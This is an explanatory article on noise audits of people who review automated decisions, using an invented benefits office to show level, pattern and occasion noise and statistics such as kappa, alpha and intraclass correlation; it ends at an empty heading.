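# Noise audits of human reviewers of automated decisions

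## What a noise audit of human reviewers measures

A noise audit measures how much judgments of the same cases differ when several people make them independently, or when one person makes them twice. Researchers have run such studies on insurance underwriters, judges and other professionals. The method also suits a newer job, in which a person checks an automated system's decisions or recommendations and can change them.

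In an invented benefits office, a computer system scores every claim being paid once a month and flags about 1,000 of them to be stopped because the claimant's declared income, payroll records and address are inconsistent. No payment stops until a reviewer has checked the flag. The flags go into a queue, and whichever of the office's ten reviewers is free next opens the file, which includes material the system does not process, such as letters, scanned payslips and notes of telephone calls. The reviewer either upholds the flag, which stops the payment, or overrides it, and the payment continues.

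A flagged case is any case that an automated system has decided, scored or marked for action and a person then reviews. In this office, it is a claim waiting in the queue. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Here an override always helps the claimant, because reviewers see only the claims the system flagged. In other settings it can hurt the person, as when a magistrate detains someone whom a risk score marks as safe.

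An override may not mean that the system made a mistake, because another reviewer might have read the same file and upheld the flag. The override rate doesn't show how often reviewers would disagree. Suppose ten reviewers each read the same 1,000 flagged claims and each override 200, so the rate is 20% whether or not they agree on which ones. At one extreme, they all override the same 200, and each override reflects something in the file. At the other, each reviewer picks 200 at random, and an override carries no information about the claimant.

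European law relies on this kind of review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or explicit consent permits such a decision, they can still demand human intervention. As of December 2026, these rules apply as first adopted, because the planned GDPR amendments have only reached the stage of a Council of the EU negotiating position, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delays that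 duty until 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on benefits, and gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 for systems already in service by the 2027 date. The invented office would fall under the rule because the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance lists as high-risk a system that flags benefit applications for a case handler to investigate.

### Noise and its three components

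Suppose that the office copies six flagged files and gives all six to three of its reviewers, Adams, Brandt and Cole. They work separately, and none of them knows that anybody else has the same files. Three months later Brandt receives the six files again, mixed in with ordinary work, and does not recognise them. These are the (equally invented) decisions:

| Claim | Adams | Brandt | Cole | Brandt, three months later |
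|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | uphold | uphold | uphold | uphold |
| 2 | uphold | override | uphold | override |
| 3 | uphold | override | uphold | uphold |
| 4 | uphold | uphold | override | uphold |
| 5 | uphold | uphold | override | uphold |
| 6 | override | override | override | override |

All three reviewers agree about claims 1 and 6. On the other four, what the claimant receives depends on who reviews the claim. This unwanted variation in judgments of the same case is called noise.

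That definition covers only unwanted variability, so it excludes disagreement among film critics, which people accept. "Noise is the variability where you don't want it," the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did most to popularise the idea, told The Conversation, an online magazine. His examples were courts and insurance underwriters, which are meant to reach the same decision whoever handles the case. The same is true of a benefits office, which applies one set of rules to everybody and doesn't let claimants choose who handles their files.

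Adams overrides one flag in six, while Brandt and Cole each override three in six. Level noise is this kind of difference in how lenient or strict reviewers are on average. Being assigned to Adams lowers a claimant's chance of having a flag overridden.

Brandt and Cole are equally lenient on average, so there is no level noise between them, but they disagree about four of the six claims. Claims 2 and 3 come from self-employed people whose income fluctuates from month to month, which Brandt thinks is normal and Cole thinks is suspicious. Claims 4 and 5 come from people who have just moved house, and the two reviewers' attitudes are reversed. Pattern noise means differences between reviewers in which cases they treat leniently or strictly, after allowing for their average leniency. It is easy to miss because Brandt and Cole would look interchangeable on a monthly list of override rates, which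 many offices could draw up from their records.

Pattern noise is also the component that may be wrongly called noise. Brandt may once have kept the books for small traders and learned that their customers pay late. If so, part of the difference between Brandt and Cole comes from knowledge that Cole lacks, and the office would lose that knowledge by training the difference away. The table alone doesn't show whether Brandt has such knowledge or simply likes the self-employed.

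Claim 3 shows occasion noise, which means differences between one reviewer's judgments of the same case at different times. Brandt overrode the flag the first time and upheld it the second, although the file had not changed. Mood, tiredness or the previous file might cause this without the reviewer being aware of it. An audit needs the second round to detect occasion noise. Without the last column of the table, Brandt's override of claim 3 would look like a settled view about self-employed claimants, and anyone analysing the results would count it as pattern noise.

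*Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, sets out this three-part division and describes the person being judged as subject to two lotteries. The first determines which reviewer they get, with that reviewer's general severity and particular sympathies. The second determines when the reviewer gets to the file.

### Measuring noise without the right answer

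In the study of noise, bias means average error in one direction, while noise means scatter. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues explain the difference with a bathroom scale in *Noise*, a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article. A scale that always reads exactly four pounds too low is badly biased but has no noise, while one that gives two different readings when the same person steps on it twice is noisy, whatever that person really weighs.

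A noise audit is possible because noise can be detected without knowing the correct answer. Someone who doesn't know their true weight can still find out that the second scale is noisy by stepping on it twice. Showing that the first scale is biased requires an independent measure of their true weight. Kahneman and colleagues make the same point with a shooting target. If somebody erases the bull's-eye after a team has fired, the holes still show whether the shots are scattered, but not whether they are off to one side.

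The same is true of the six claims. Suppose the first five claimants had lost their entitlement and the system was wrong only about the sixth. Adams then made no mistakes on the first reading, while Brandt and Cole made two each. Every mistake let a payment continue that should have stopped, so the reviewers as a group were biased towards leniency. Now suppose only the first claimant had lost the entitlement. Brandt and Cole again made two mistakes each, but Adams made four, and every mistake cut off somebody who was entitled to the money. The bias is now towards harshness, although the table and the amount of disagreement are unchanged.

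If each claim has one right answer under the rules, we can work out a minimum number of errors from the table. When two reviewers disagree about whether to stop a payment, one of them is wrong. Brandt and Cole disagreed on four claims in the first round, so they made at least four mistakes between them, whichever of the two suppositions is true.

Reviewers can agree with each other and still make any number of errors. All three reviewers upheld the flag on claim 1, and all three may have been wrong. A manager could get a perfect score in a noise audit by telling the reviewers to uphold every flag, but their reviews would then have no value because they would never overturn a wrong one.

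If bias matters as much as noise, an office might want to measure both, but measuring bias requires knowing which judgments were right, and the office often never finds out. Kahneman and colleagues point out that loan officers may wait years to see how an approved loan turns out, and almost never learn what became of an applicant they rejected. The benefits office has a similar difficulty. A claimant whose payment stops may appeal, but may also find work, move away or give up, and none of those three outcomes shows whether stopping the payment was right. A noise audit avoids the wait because it compares judgments with one another.

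The word "bias" can be confusing because psychologists also use it for a mental mechanism that produces errors, such as overconfidence. Kahneman used it that way with The Conversation, in an example about a fingerprint examiner. If the examiner sees only the print and declares a match on one day and an inconclusive result on another, the difference is noise. If the examiner changes the answer after hearing that the ballistics evidence points elsewhere, Kahneman called it bias. Such a mechanism can create average error when it pushes every examiner the same way, and it can create noise when only some of them have heard about the other evidence. Everyone in a noise audit must therefore receive exactly the same file, including the covering note, or the study will mix differences in judgment with differences in information.

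### Why ordinary work does not reveal noise

Nobody can find noise in a single judgment. Brandt's override of the flag on claim 2 looks sensible on its own and comes with a sensible reason, and Cole's decision to uphold the same flag looks sensible too. The inconsistency appears only when the two decisions are compared. In ordinary work, the benefits office never has two decisions to compare, because each claim goes to one reviewer.

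European law requires paired judgments in one area, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The European Commission's text of Article 14 of the AI Act bars any action on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work where it considers the requirement disproportionate. An operator who kept both people's answers could use them in a noise audit. For benefit claims, one reviewer will be enough to satisfy the Act.

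Override rates from live work can hint at level noise. If Adams overrides far fewer flags than Cole over a year, Adams may be more severe, or may have received stronger flags. An audit rules out the second explanation because both reviewers judge the same files.

A fixed formula returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, and Kahneman and colleagues count this as the key advantage of algorithms over professionals. Some automated systems lack this consistency, such as a chatbot that answers the same question differently on two runs. The invented office's flagging system uses a fixed formula, so it would flag claim 3 in both March and June, though it might be wrong both times. Any noise in the final decisions therefore comes from the reviewers. A reviewer who overrides flags at random will sometimes clear a claimant whom the system wrongly flagged, so a correct override does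 not prove that the reviewer noticed anything in the file.

### From unequal sentences to the noise audit

Concern about inconsistent judgments is older than the term "noise audit", and much of it came from the criminal courts. In *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, complained that American judges had almost unlimited discretion and that a prisoner's sentence depended heavily on which judge imposed it. Researchers tested his complaint by giving judges identical case files. In 1984 the US Congress created a commission to write binding sentencing guidelines, which narrowed judges' choices until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005.

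Psychologists had meanwhile been studying the same problem in other professions, usually under the name of reliability, meaning how closely repeated judgments of the same cases agree. For example, they asked pathologists to grade the same biopsies twice and software developers to estimate the same task on two different days. In a 2016 article, Kahneman, Andrew Rosenfield, Linnea Gandhi and Tom Blaser gave this existing measurement a name and a use inside companies. The article begins with a customer of a financial firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices, got two very different quotes and took the business to a competitor. The customer had unintentionally run the experiment the article recommends, which is to have several professionals independently evaluate a few realistic cases and see how much their judgments differ. "We call such experiments noise audits,"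 they wrote. The 2021 book extended the idea from companies to courts, hospitals and government offices.

Kahneman and colleagues also suggested replacing noisy judgment with simple rules where practical. But they wrote that people must keep ultimate control, and that managers need the authority to override an algorithm in clear-cut cases, for instance when a firm learns something new about a borrower whose loan the algorithm has approved. Claim 6, on which every reviewer overrode the flag, could be such a case. Claims 2 to 5 are harder to call clear-cut, because trained colleagues decided the other way on the same file. All of these overrides look alike in the office's own records, which hold only one decision for each claim.

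## How disagreement between reviewers is calculated

After several people have judged the same files, an analyst calculates how much their answers differ. The formula depends on the kind of answer. Underwriters and loan officers name amounts of money, which can differ by a little or a lot. Reviewers of flagged cases usually answer yes or no, so any two answers can only match or not match.

### Amounts of money

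For two amounts a and b, the usual measure is the relative difference, which is the gap between them divided by their average:

relative difference = |a − b| ÷ ((a + b) ÷ 2)

Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade website, gives the example of two underwriters who set annual premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 for the same policy. Dividing the $7,200 difference by the $13,100 average gives a disagreement of 55%. Using the average puts cheap and expensive policies on the same scale and avoids treating either underwriter's quote as the standard. The result is lower than some readers would expect, because the higher quote is 76% above the lower one.

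When more than two people have judged a case, Kahneman and colleagues calculate the relative difference for every pair and average the results. This average is the difference a customer should expect between the judgments of two professionals picked at random.

### Splitting error and noise into parts

Relative differences don't divide neatly into level noise and pattern noise. Variances do, so the formulas for the components use squares. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer doctors, give the two identities from the book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein:

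mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Noise in these formulas is a standard deviation, and system noise means all the variation among people who judge the same case.

Suppose the correct premium for the policy above was $12,000. One quote was $2,500 too low and the other $4,700 too high, so the average of the squared errors is 14.17 million. The quotes were $1,100 too high on average, which is the bias, and each was $3,600 away from their average, which is the noise. Squaring those two numbers gives 1.21 million and 12.96 million, which add up to the same 14.17 million.

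If the correct premium had been $13,100, the bias would have been zero, but the insurer would still have made two mistakes that don't cancel out. Insurance Thought Leadership points out that quoting too low gives money away or wins unprofitable business, and quoting too high sends customers to competitors.

The first identity applies only where a true value exists. The book therefore excludes evaluative judgments from it, as Hai-Jew (2023) notes in *Book review*. A benefit claim has a true value if the rules determine who is entitled, but it is much less clear that a prison sentence has one.

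The second identity does not require a true value, so the invented benefits office can apply it to the six claims that Adams, Brandt and Cole all read. The office counts an override as 1 and an upheld flag as 0, and uses only the first round of decisions.

- **System noise²** is the variance among the three reviewers on each claim, averaged over the claims. It is zero for claims 1 and 6, where they agreed, and 0.222 for each of the other four, where one reviewer differed from the other two. The average is 0.148.
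- **Level noise²** is the variance of the reviewers' override rates. Adams overrode one flag in six and the others three in six, which gives 0.025.
- **Pattern noise²** is the remainder, 0.123.

Level noise, the only part that shows up in override rates, therefore makes up just a sixth of the total.

Pattern noise can also be calculated claim by claim. On claim 2, the reviewers' average decision was 0.33. Brandt's override rate is 0.11 above the group's, so given this general leniency, we would expect a decision of 0.44. Brandt's actual decision was 1, which leaves a pattern error of 0.56. Hai-Jew quotes the book's observation that these errors add up to zero for every judge and for every case. The variance is the average of their squares, which don't cancel out.

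Wahid and colleagues describe occasion noise as a subset of pattern noise, so pattern noise² is the sum of a stable part and an occasion part. The first round gives only the sum, so any occasion noise in Brandt's override of claim 3 is included in the 0.123.

The first identity is harder to apply to yes/no decisions. According to the book, reducing noise lowers overall error as much as reducing bias by the same amount. That is true if the other term stays fixed, but it can't when the decision is yes/no and concerns a single case. Suppose a claimant is entitled to the money and 40% of reviewers would override the flag. Bias² is 0.6² = 0.36 and noise² is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Their sum is 0.60, the share of reviewers who get the claim wrong. If the manager trains everyone to uphold flags like this one, the noise disappears, but all the reviewers get the claim wrong.

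### Raw agreement and the problem of rare overrides

The most direct measure for yes/no decisions is raw agreement, the share of paired decisions that match. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) used it to measure both reproducibility, how often different examiners reached the same decision on the same prints, and repeatability, how often one examiner did so twice. A noise audit needs both. To measure repeatability, they gave 72 examiners 25 comparisons that each had already made about seven months earlier, without telling them so. The examiners repeated 90.0% of their decisions when the two prints came from the same finger and 85.9% when they did not. Agreement was very high on some pairs of prints and very low on others, which these averages don't show.

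With three or more reviewers, the analyst finds the share of reviewer pairs that agree on each case and then averages those shares over all the cases. In the invented office, all three pairs agree on claims 1 and 6, and only one of the three agrees on each of the other claims, so raw agreement is 56%.

Ulery and colleagues warn that people would often agree even if they were guessing, and more often when one answer is much more common than the other. This matters when reviewers rarely override flags. If two reviewers each override 10% of flags at random, they both uphold 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the flags and both override 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance.

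Cohen's kappa is the standard correction. As *Beyond kappa* sets out, it compares the agreement that two raters achieved with the agreement they would reach if their answers were unrelated:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. For the two random reviewers, observed and chance agreement are both 82%, so kappa is 0.

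Another remedy is to count agreement on overrides alone. The analyst doubles the number of flags that both reviewers overrode and divides by the total number of overrides the two made. The table shows how the three measures compare when two reviewers judge the same 1,000 flags and each overrides 100.

| Flags that both override | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Agreement on overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
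| 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 0% |
| 10 (expected by chance) | 82% | 0 | 10% |
| 60 | 92% | 0.56 | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Raw agreement can't fall below 80% here, even if the reviewers never override the same flag. Agreement on overrides is the chance that when one of these reviewers overrides a flag, the other did too. It is the easiest of the three measures to explain to a manager, but it should be reported alongside the score expected by chance. Reviewers who each override 10% of flags at random would score about 10% on this measure, and those who each override half would score about 50%.

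A well-known drawback of kappa is that it can fall when one answer becomes more common, even if the reviewers are just as skilled. Suppose reviewers each judge nine flags out of ten correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 82% of flags, however many deserve an override. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the flags deserve an override, but 0.25 if only one in twenty does. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes such results either to a very common outcome or to an evaluator who strongly favours one answer. Critics whose case is summarised in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* consider kappa too conservative, because two raters may put most cases in one class when most cases belong there, and kappa still counts the resulting agreement as chance.

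That criticism is weaker when applied to a review desk. When one flag in twenty deserves an override, the imagined reviewers override 14% of all flags, and only about a third of those overrides are right. An override is therefore much weaker evidence that a flag deserved one than it would be in the evenly divided queue. The lower kappa reflects this difference and should not be taken as a sign that the reviewers are worse at reading files.

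Statisticians have also proposed indices that stay high when one answer dominates. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares several, and one called AC1 came out very close to raw agreement in a case where the raters agreed on only one of the two categories. This is a serious weakness in an audit of overrides. Two reviewers who each override 10% of flags at random agree 82% of the time by chance, but AC1's formula puts chance agreement at 18%, which gives them a score of 0.78 that a manager could easily mistake for a good result.

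Ulery and colleagues reported raw agreement as their main measure and put a chance-corrected measure in a supplement, reasoning that any correction for chance assumes something about how people guess. An audit can avoid much of the argument over which measure to use by publishing four counts: the flags both reviewers overrode, those both upheld, those only the first overrode, and those only the second overrode. Anyone can calculate all of these indices from them.

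### More reviewers, missing files and scores

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers who have both judged every case. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of reviewers, even if some of them skipped some cases. When reviewers give scores, alpha can count a one-point gap on a seven-point scale as a smaller disagreement than a six-point gap, whereas ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike.

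alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the amount that would result from shuffling all the answers among all the files. In the invented office, 44% of the paired decisions disagree. Shuffling the 7 overrides and 11 upheld flags would produce 50% disagreement on average, so alpha is 0.12. This example only illustrates the calculation, because six claims are too few for a reliable alpha. Because the shuffle mixes the reviewers' answers, alpha also treats a difference in leniency as disagreement. Cohen's kappa calculates expected disagreement from each reviewer's own override rate, so it partly allows for differences in leniency.

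Alpha doesn't solve the problem of rare overrides, because it also measures agreement against chance. Adding reviewers doesn't solve it either. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, which compared indices for three raters, found that kappa-type measures could still be very low when raw agreement was high.

For scores and amounts, researchers often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in judgments that comes from differences between the cases. If the ICC of a single review is 0.25, a quarter of the variance comes from the cases, and the rest depends on who reviewed them and when. The ICC also provides an estimate of how reliable an average of several reviews would be, which kappa and alpha do not directly supply. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, if one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability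 kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). For four reviews with an ICC of 0.25 each, the average would have a reliability of 0.57. The ICC matters for accuracy as well as consistency, because low reliability limits how valid a judgment can be.

In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues calculated ICCs for reviewers of grant applications at four Norwegian research funders. A single review had an ICC of between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised the ICC to between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. To reach 0.75, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

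The Foundation Dam had the lowest ICC of the funders, even though its reviewers disagreed least. On a scale from 1 to 7, their scores were on average 0.54 points from the mean for the application. But scores varied little overall, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications. A queue of flagged cases may well have the same problem, because the system selects claims that resemble one another. An ICC or kappa from such a queue is not comparable with one from the whole caseload.

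### Separating inconsistency from lasting differences

If two reviewers each read the same files twice, a short calculation can separate occasion noise from lasting differences between the reviewers. None of the agreement measures described so far can do this with a single round of decisions.

Assume that Brandt would override a particular flag with probability p each time the file came up, and Cole with probability q, and that every reading is independent of the others. They disagree when one overrides and the other doesn't:

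disagreement rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

A reviewer's flip rate is the chance that two readings of the same file produce different decisions. It is 2p(1 − p) for Brandt and 2q(1 − q) for Cole, and the average of the two is:

average flip rate = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves p² + q² − 2pq, so:

disagreement rate − average flip rate = (p − q)²

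If Brandt overrides the flag with probability 0.8 and Cole with probability 0.3, they disagree 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. Brandt's flip rate, the chance of deciding the same case differently a second time, is 32%, and Cole's is 42%. The average, 37%, is the part of their disagreement that comes from each reviewer's own inconsistency, and it makes up more than half of the total. The remaining 25 percentage points equal the square of the gap between their probabilities (0.5²) and come from a lasting difference between them.

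Nobody can observe p and q from two readings of one file, but the identity also holds for averages over many files. The average of (p − q)² equals the square of the average gap, which is level noise between the two reviewers, plus the variance of the gap from file to file, which is stable pattern noise. If Brandt had probability 0.8 and Cole 0.3 on every file, all 25 points would be level noise. If those were their probabilities for self-employed claimants, and the reverse held for an equal number of claimants who had just moved house, their override rates would be the same and all 25 points would be stable pattern noise.

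Food microbiologists make the same comparison when several laboratories test identical samples for a germ. *Analysing collaborative trials for qualitative microbiological methods* calls agreement within a laboratory "accordance" and agreement between laboratories "concordance". *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions* (Takeshita and Suzuki, 2020) gives the formula for any number of laboratories. The total variance of a yes/no result is the average of p(1 − p) across laboratories plus the variance of p between them.

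In one trial, ten laboratories each tested for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* five times. Eight laboratories detected it every time, and two detected it three times out of five. The estimated variance was 0.060 within laboratories and 0.016 between them, so nearly four-fifths of the total of 0.076 came from inconsistent results within the same laboratory. Two tests from different laboratories would disagree 15.2% of the time, which is twice the total variance, and two from the same laboratory would disagree 12% of the time, which is twice the within-laboratory variance. The difference of 3.2 points is the average (p − q)², where p and q are two laboratories' probabilities of detecting the bacterium.

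For human reviewers, the weak point is the assumption that repeat readings are independent. Hai-Jew quotes the book's warning that people who recognise a problem repeat their earlier answer, both to save effort and to stay consistent. Their flip rates are then too low, and the subtraction counts some occasion noise as lasting differences. If the rules changed between the two rounds, flip rates would be too high, because the analyst would count justified changes of decision as flips. In the invented office, Brandt and Cole disagreed on four of six claims and Brandt flipped on one of six, but the office can't do the subtraction yet because Cole has read each file only once.

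### A variance split from 134,991 grant reviews

The Norwegian grant study is a large example of what a single round of judgments can show. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews, written between 2013 and 2024, of 28,573 applications. After excluding incomplete records and applications with fewer than two comparable reviews, they fitted their model to 89,284 reviews by 3,974 reviewers.

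They did not split the variance of the scores themselves. For each review, they took the distance between its score and the average score for that application, ignoring whether it was higher or lower. The average distance was 0.57 points. They then asked where the variation in these distances came from:

| Source of variation in disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Residual | 55.2% |
| Application | 24.1% |
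| Funder | 17.0% |
| Reviewer | 3.1% |
| Funding programme | 0.5% |

The application share means that some proposals divided their reviewers more than others did. The funder share comes almost entirely from one small foundation, the Kavli Trust, which had only twelve reviewers. When Hesselberg and colleagues left out the trust, the funder share fell to 0.5%.

The 3.1% for reviewers reflects a stable tendency to score close to colleagues or far from them. This is related to level noise but differs from it, because a reviewer who was far too generous to half the applications and far too harsh to the others would also be consistently far from colleagues. In a separate, more direct test of leniency, Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every reviewer's scores to remove general leniency or strictness, and average disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. The funders matched reviewers to applications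 by expertise instead of at random, so the adjustment may also have removed some real differences in quality. Even so, little of the disagreement seems to have come from some reviewers being generally harsher than others.

The residual is the variation left after the model accounts for the application, the reviewer, the programme and the funder. It includes both stable pattern noise and occasion noise, which the study can't separate because no reviewer assessed the same application twice. Studies with repeated measurements can separate them. For example, the formulas in *Body composition monitoring in children and adolescents* have one term for the way a particular rater measures a particular child and another for leftover error.

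Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that calibration exercises, bias training and changes to the pool of reviewers are unlikely to reduce disagreement much on their own. Their figures support this for training aimed at general leniency. The case is weaker for other training, because some of the residual may consist of stable habits, such as marking down a certain kind of proposal, that reviewers could discuss and change. Training would do little to reduce occasion noise, whereas averaging several independent reviews reduces both occasion noise and the noise from stable habits.

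Some of this disagreement may be desirable. Hesselberg and colleagues found that scores from external experts, whom funders choose for their knowledge of the subject, were further apart than other reviewers' scores, by about 15% of the average distance. The researchers had predicted that the experts would agree more. They suggest that experts may notice more of the problems on which informed people differ, though the experts may also have received the most complex applications.

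## What disagreement implies about the information in an override

When a reviewer decides the same file differently on two readings, nothing in the file explains the change. A reviewer who does this often cannot be following the facts closely. Classical test theory, psychologists' standard account of measurement error, gives an upper limit on how closely such a reviewer's decisions can match the truth, based on how consistent that reviewer is over time. Disagreement between two reviewers puts a much looser limit on what either of them can know.

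### The reliability ceiling

Classical test theory treats each judgment X as the sum of a true score T and an error E. The true score is not the right answer. It is the average judgment the reviewer would reach after reading the same file afresh many times, so a reviewer who always misreads payslips has true scores that contain the mistake. Reliability, R, is the share of the variance in judgments that comes from true scores:

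R = variance of T ÷ variance of X

If the errors on two readings are independent, R equals the correlation between the readings, or retest reliability. Let Y be the right answer. Errors unrelated to Y scatter the judgments without bringing them any closer to it, so:

correlation of X with Y = correlation of T with Y × √R

No correlation exceeds 1, so a reviewer's correlation with the truth cannot exceed √R. For a reviewer with a retest reliability of 0.25, the maximum is 0.5. Trafimow (2019), in *Drawing Conclusions about Reliability Without Measuring It*, calls this upper limit on validity a truism. The limit also implies that if a reviewer's decisions correlate at 0.5 with the right answers, their retest reliability must be at least 0.25, even if nobody has measured it.

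A reviewer whose decisions correlate at 0.5 with the right answers can be right 75% of the time. Suppose half the flags in the invented benefits office deserve an override, and a reviewer decides three flags in four correctly, with mistakes falling at random. These decisions correlate at 0.5 with the right answers. On a second reading, the reviewer changes 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the decisions, which gives a retest reliability of 0.25. The correlation of 0.5 is therefore exactly at the ceiling for that reliability.

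For yes/no decisions, the ceiling can be written in terms of the flip rate f, the chance that two readings of the same file produce different decisions:

highest possible share of correct decisions = (1 + √(1 − 2f)) ÷ 2

At a flip rate of 10%, at most 95% of decisions can be correct. At 50%, the rate expected from coin tosses, at most half can be. The formula gives only a maximum, because a reviewer who got three in four flags wrong would flip 37.5% of the time, the same as one who got three in four right. When few flags deserve an override, a reviewer can score well by upholding everything, so the correlation is the better guide.

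The ceiling depends on assumptions that a real audit can violate. The readings must be independent, because reviewers who remember their earlier answers make both the retest correlation and the ceiling too high. The two readings must also share the same true scores and the same amount of error. If Cole guessed throughout a rushed first round and then decided every claim correctly in the second, the rounds would be uncorrelated, and the formula would give a ceiling of zero for a perfect second round. Finally, the errors must be unrelated to the truth. This is a safe assumption when the reviewer has only the file, but not if the claimant telephones between the readings.

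Estimates of the ceiling can also be very imprecise. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares language models' ratings with workers' ratings across occupations, estimates the reliability of the workers' average ratings at 0.093. That gives a ceiling of about 0.30, but the reported interval for the underlying correlation would put it anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. The paper warns that the 0.30 figure depends on the assumptions and is not a universal limit, and that its calculation, which compares different raters, cannot replace repeated ratings of the same response.

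A single reliability figure for a reviewer can hide large differences between files. *Rho-Perfect* (2026) points out that the usual reliability measures assume equal noise on every item. Suppose a reviewer always decides half the files correctly and tosses a coin for the rest. The overall flip rate is 25%, but every override in the clear half is right. Low average reliability is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an override on a file that the reviewer would decide the same way every time.

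### Why disagreement between reviewers is weaker evidence

If one reviewer always decides correctly and another tosses a coin for every flag, they will disagree on half the flags and their decisions will have zero correlation. Treating that correlation as each reviewer's reliability would imply that neither reviewer's overrides carry information, which is true only of the coin-flipper's.

The correlation between two reviewers equals the reliability of each only if they share the same true scores and make equally large errors. *The relative area score for sublingual varices reliability measurement*, a study of how doctors grade images of veins under the tongue, made this assumption when it split 23 medical experts into two groups of about equal size and correlated the groups' average scores. Equal error is plausible for two averages of about a dozen people each, but much less so for two individuals.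 If two reviewers' judgments are related only through the truth, the correlation between them is the product of their separate correlations with the truth. A correlation of 0.25 could come from two reviewers who each correlate 0.5 with the truth, or from one who correlates perfectly and another who correlates 0.25.

A second round of readings would identify the coin-flipper, who would change half of their own decisions while the perfect reviewer changed none. But it could not show that the perfect reviewer's decisions were correct, because someone who decided every flag wrongly would be just as consistent and would also disagree with the coin-flipper half the time.

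Two reviewers' scores can be uncorrelated even when both reviewers are well informed. Suppose entitlement depends equally on two unrelated clues, one in the payslips and the other in the letters. Brandt scores each claim using only the payslips, and Cole uses only the letters. Their scores have zero correlation with each other, but each correlates at 0.71 with true entitlement, and ranking the claims by the average of the two scores puts them all in the correct order.

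Disagreement does limit the reviewers as a group. If k reviewers all correlate with one another at r, where r is zero or more, the average of their squared correlations with the truth cannot exceed:

(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

For two uncorrelated reviewers the limit is 0.5. The perfect reviewer and the coin-flipper reach it with squared correlations of 1 and 0, and Brandt and Cole reach it with 0.5 each. For ten uncorrelated reviewers the limit is 0.1, so one could be perfect if the other nine knew nothing, or all ten could have a correlation of 0.32. As the number of reviewers grows, the limit approaches r, the correlation between reviewers. Its square root is therefore a reasonable ceiling for the typical reviewer in a large office, but not for any particular one.

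People also make the opposite mistake of treating agreement between two humans as the best that anybody could achieve. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that studies of machine marking have done this, and that agreement between two human markers generally understates the ceiling, especially when the markers are noisy. A machine can match the average of two markers more closely than they match each other, because the average contains less noise. Similarly, two equally good reviewers whose judgments correlate at only 0.25 with each other may each correlate at 0.5 with the truth.

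### Averaging noisy reviews

Combining noisy answers can reveal the information they contain. A textbook chapter from the Personality Project describes a hypothetical exercise in which students toss a coin before reporting their ages, adding a year for heads or subtracting one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but if the students repeat the exercise ten times, each student's average will be close to their real age.

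The Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain in reliability from averaging reviewers whose errors are independent. If four reviewers each have a reliability of 0.25, their average has a reliability of 0.57, which raises the ceiling on their correlation with the truth from 0.5 to 0.76. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a similar gain for people's ratings of how safe a place looks in an image. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, and the highest correlation any model could reach with the human ratings rose from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

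A benefits office must either stop a payment or allow it, so it would probably combine reviewers' decisions by majority vote. Voting reduces random error but amplifies errors that most reviewers share. If three reviewers each decide a flag correctly with probability 0.75, and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. On a type of claim that most reviewers misunderstand, so that each has only a 25% chance of being right, the majority is right 16% of the time.

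Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a single office, where everyone has had the same training. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile because each extra one adds little. This is true whether the experts share knowledge or mistakes, and high correlations don't show which they share.

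An office can make this worse by rewarding agreement. Linacre argues in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* that raters under pressure to agree end up acting as one judge. Their measured reliability rises, but their ratings become less valid because each contributes less independent information. If Brandt learned to decide as Cole does, having both review a file would give the office no more information than having one of them review it.

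### Agreement without accuracy

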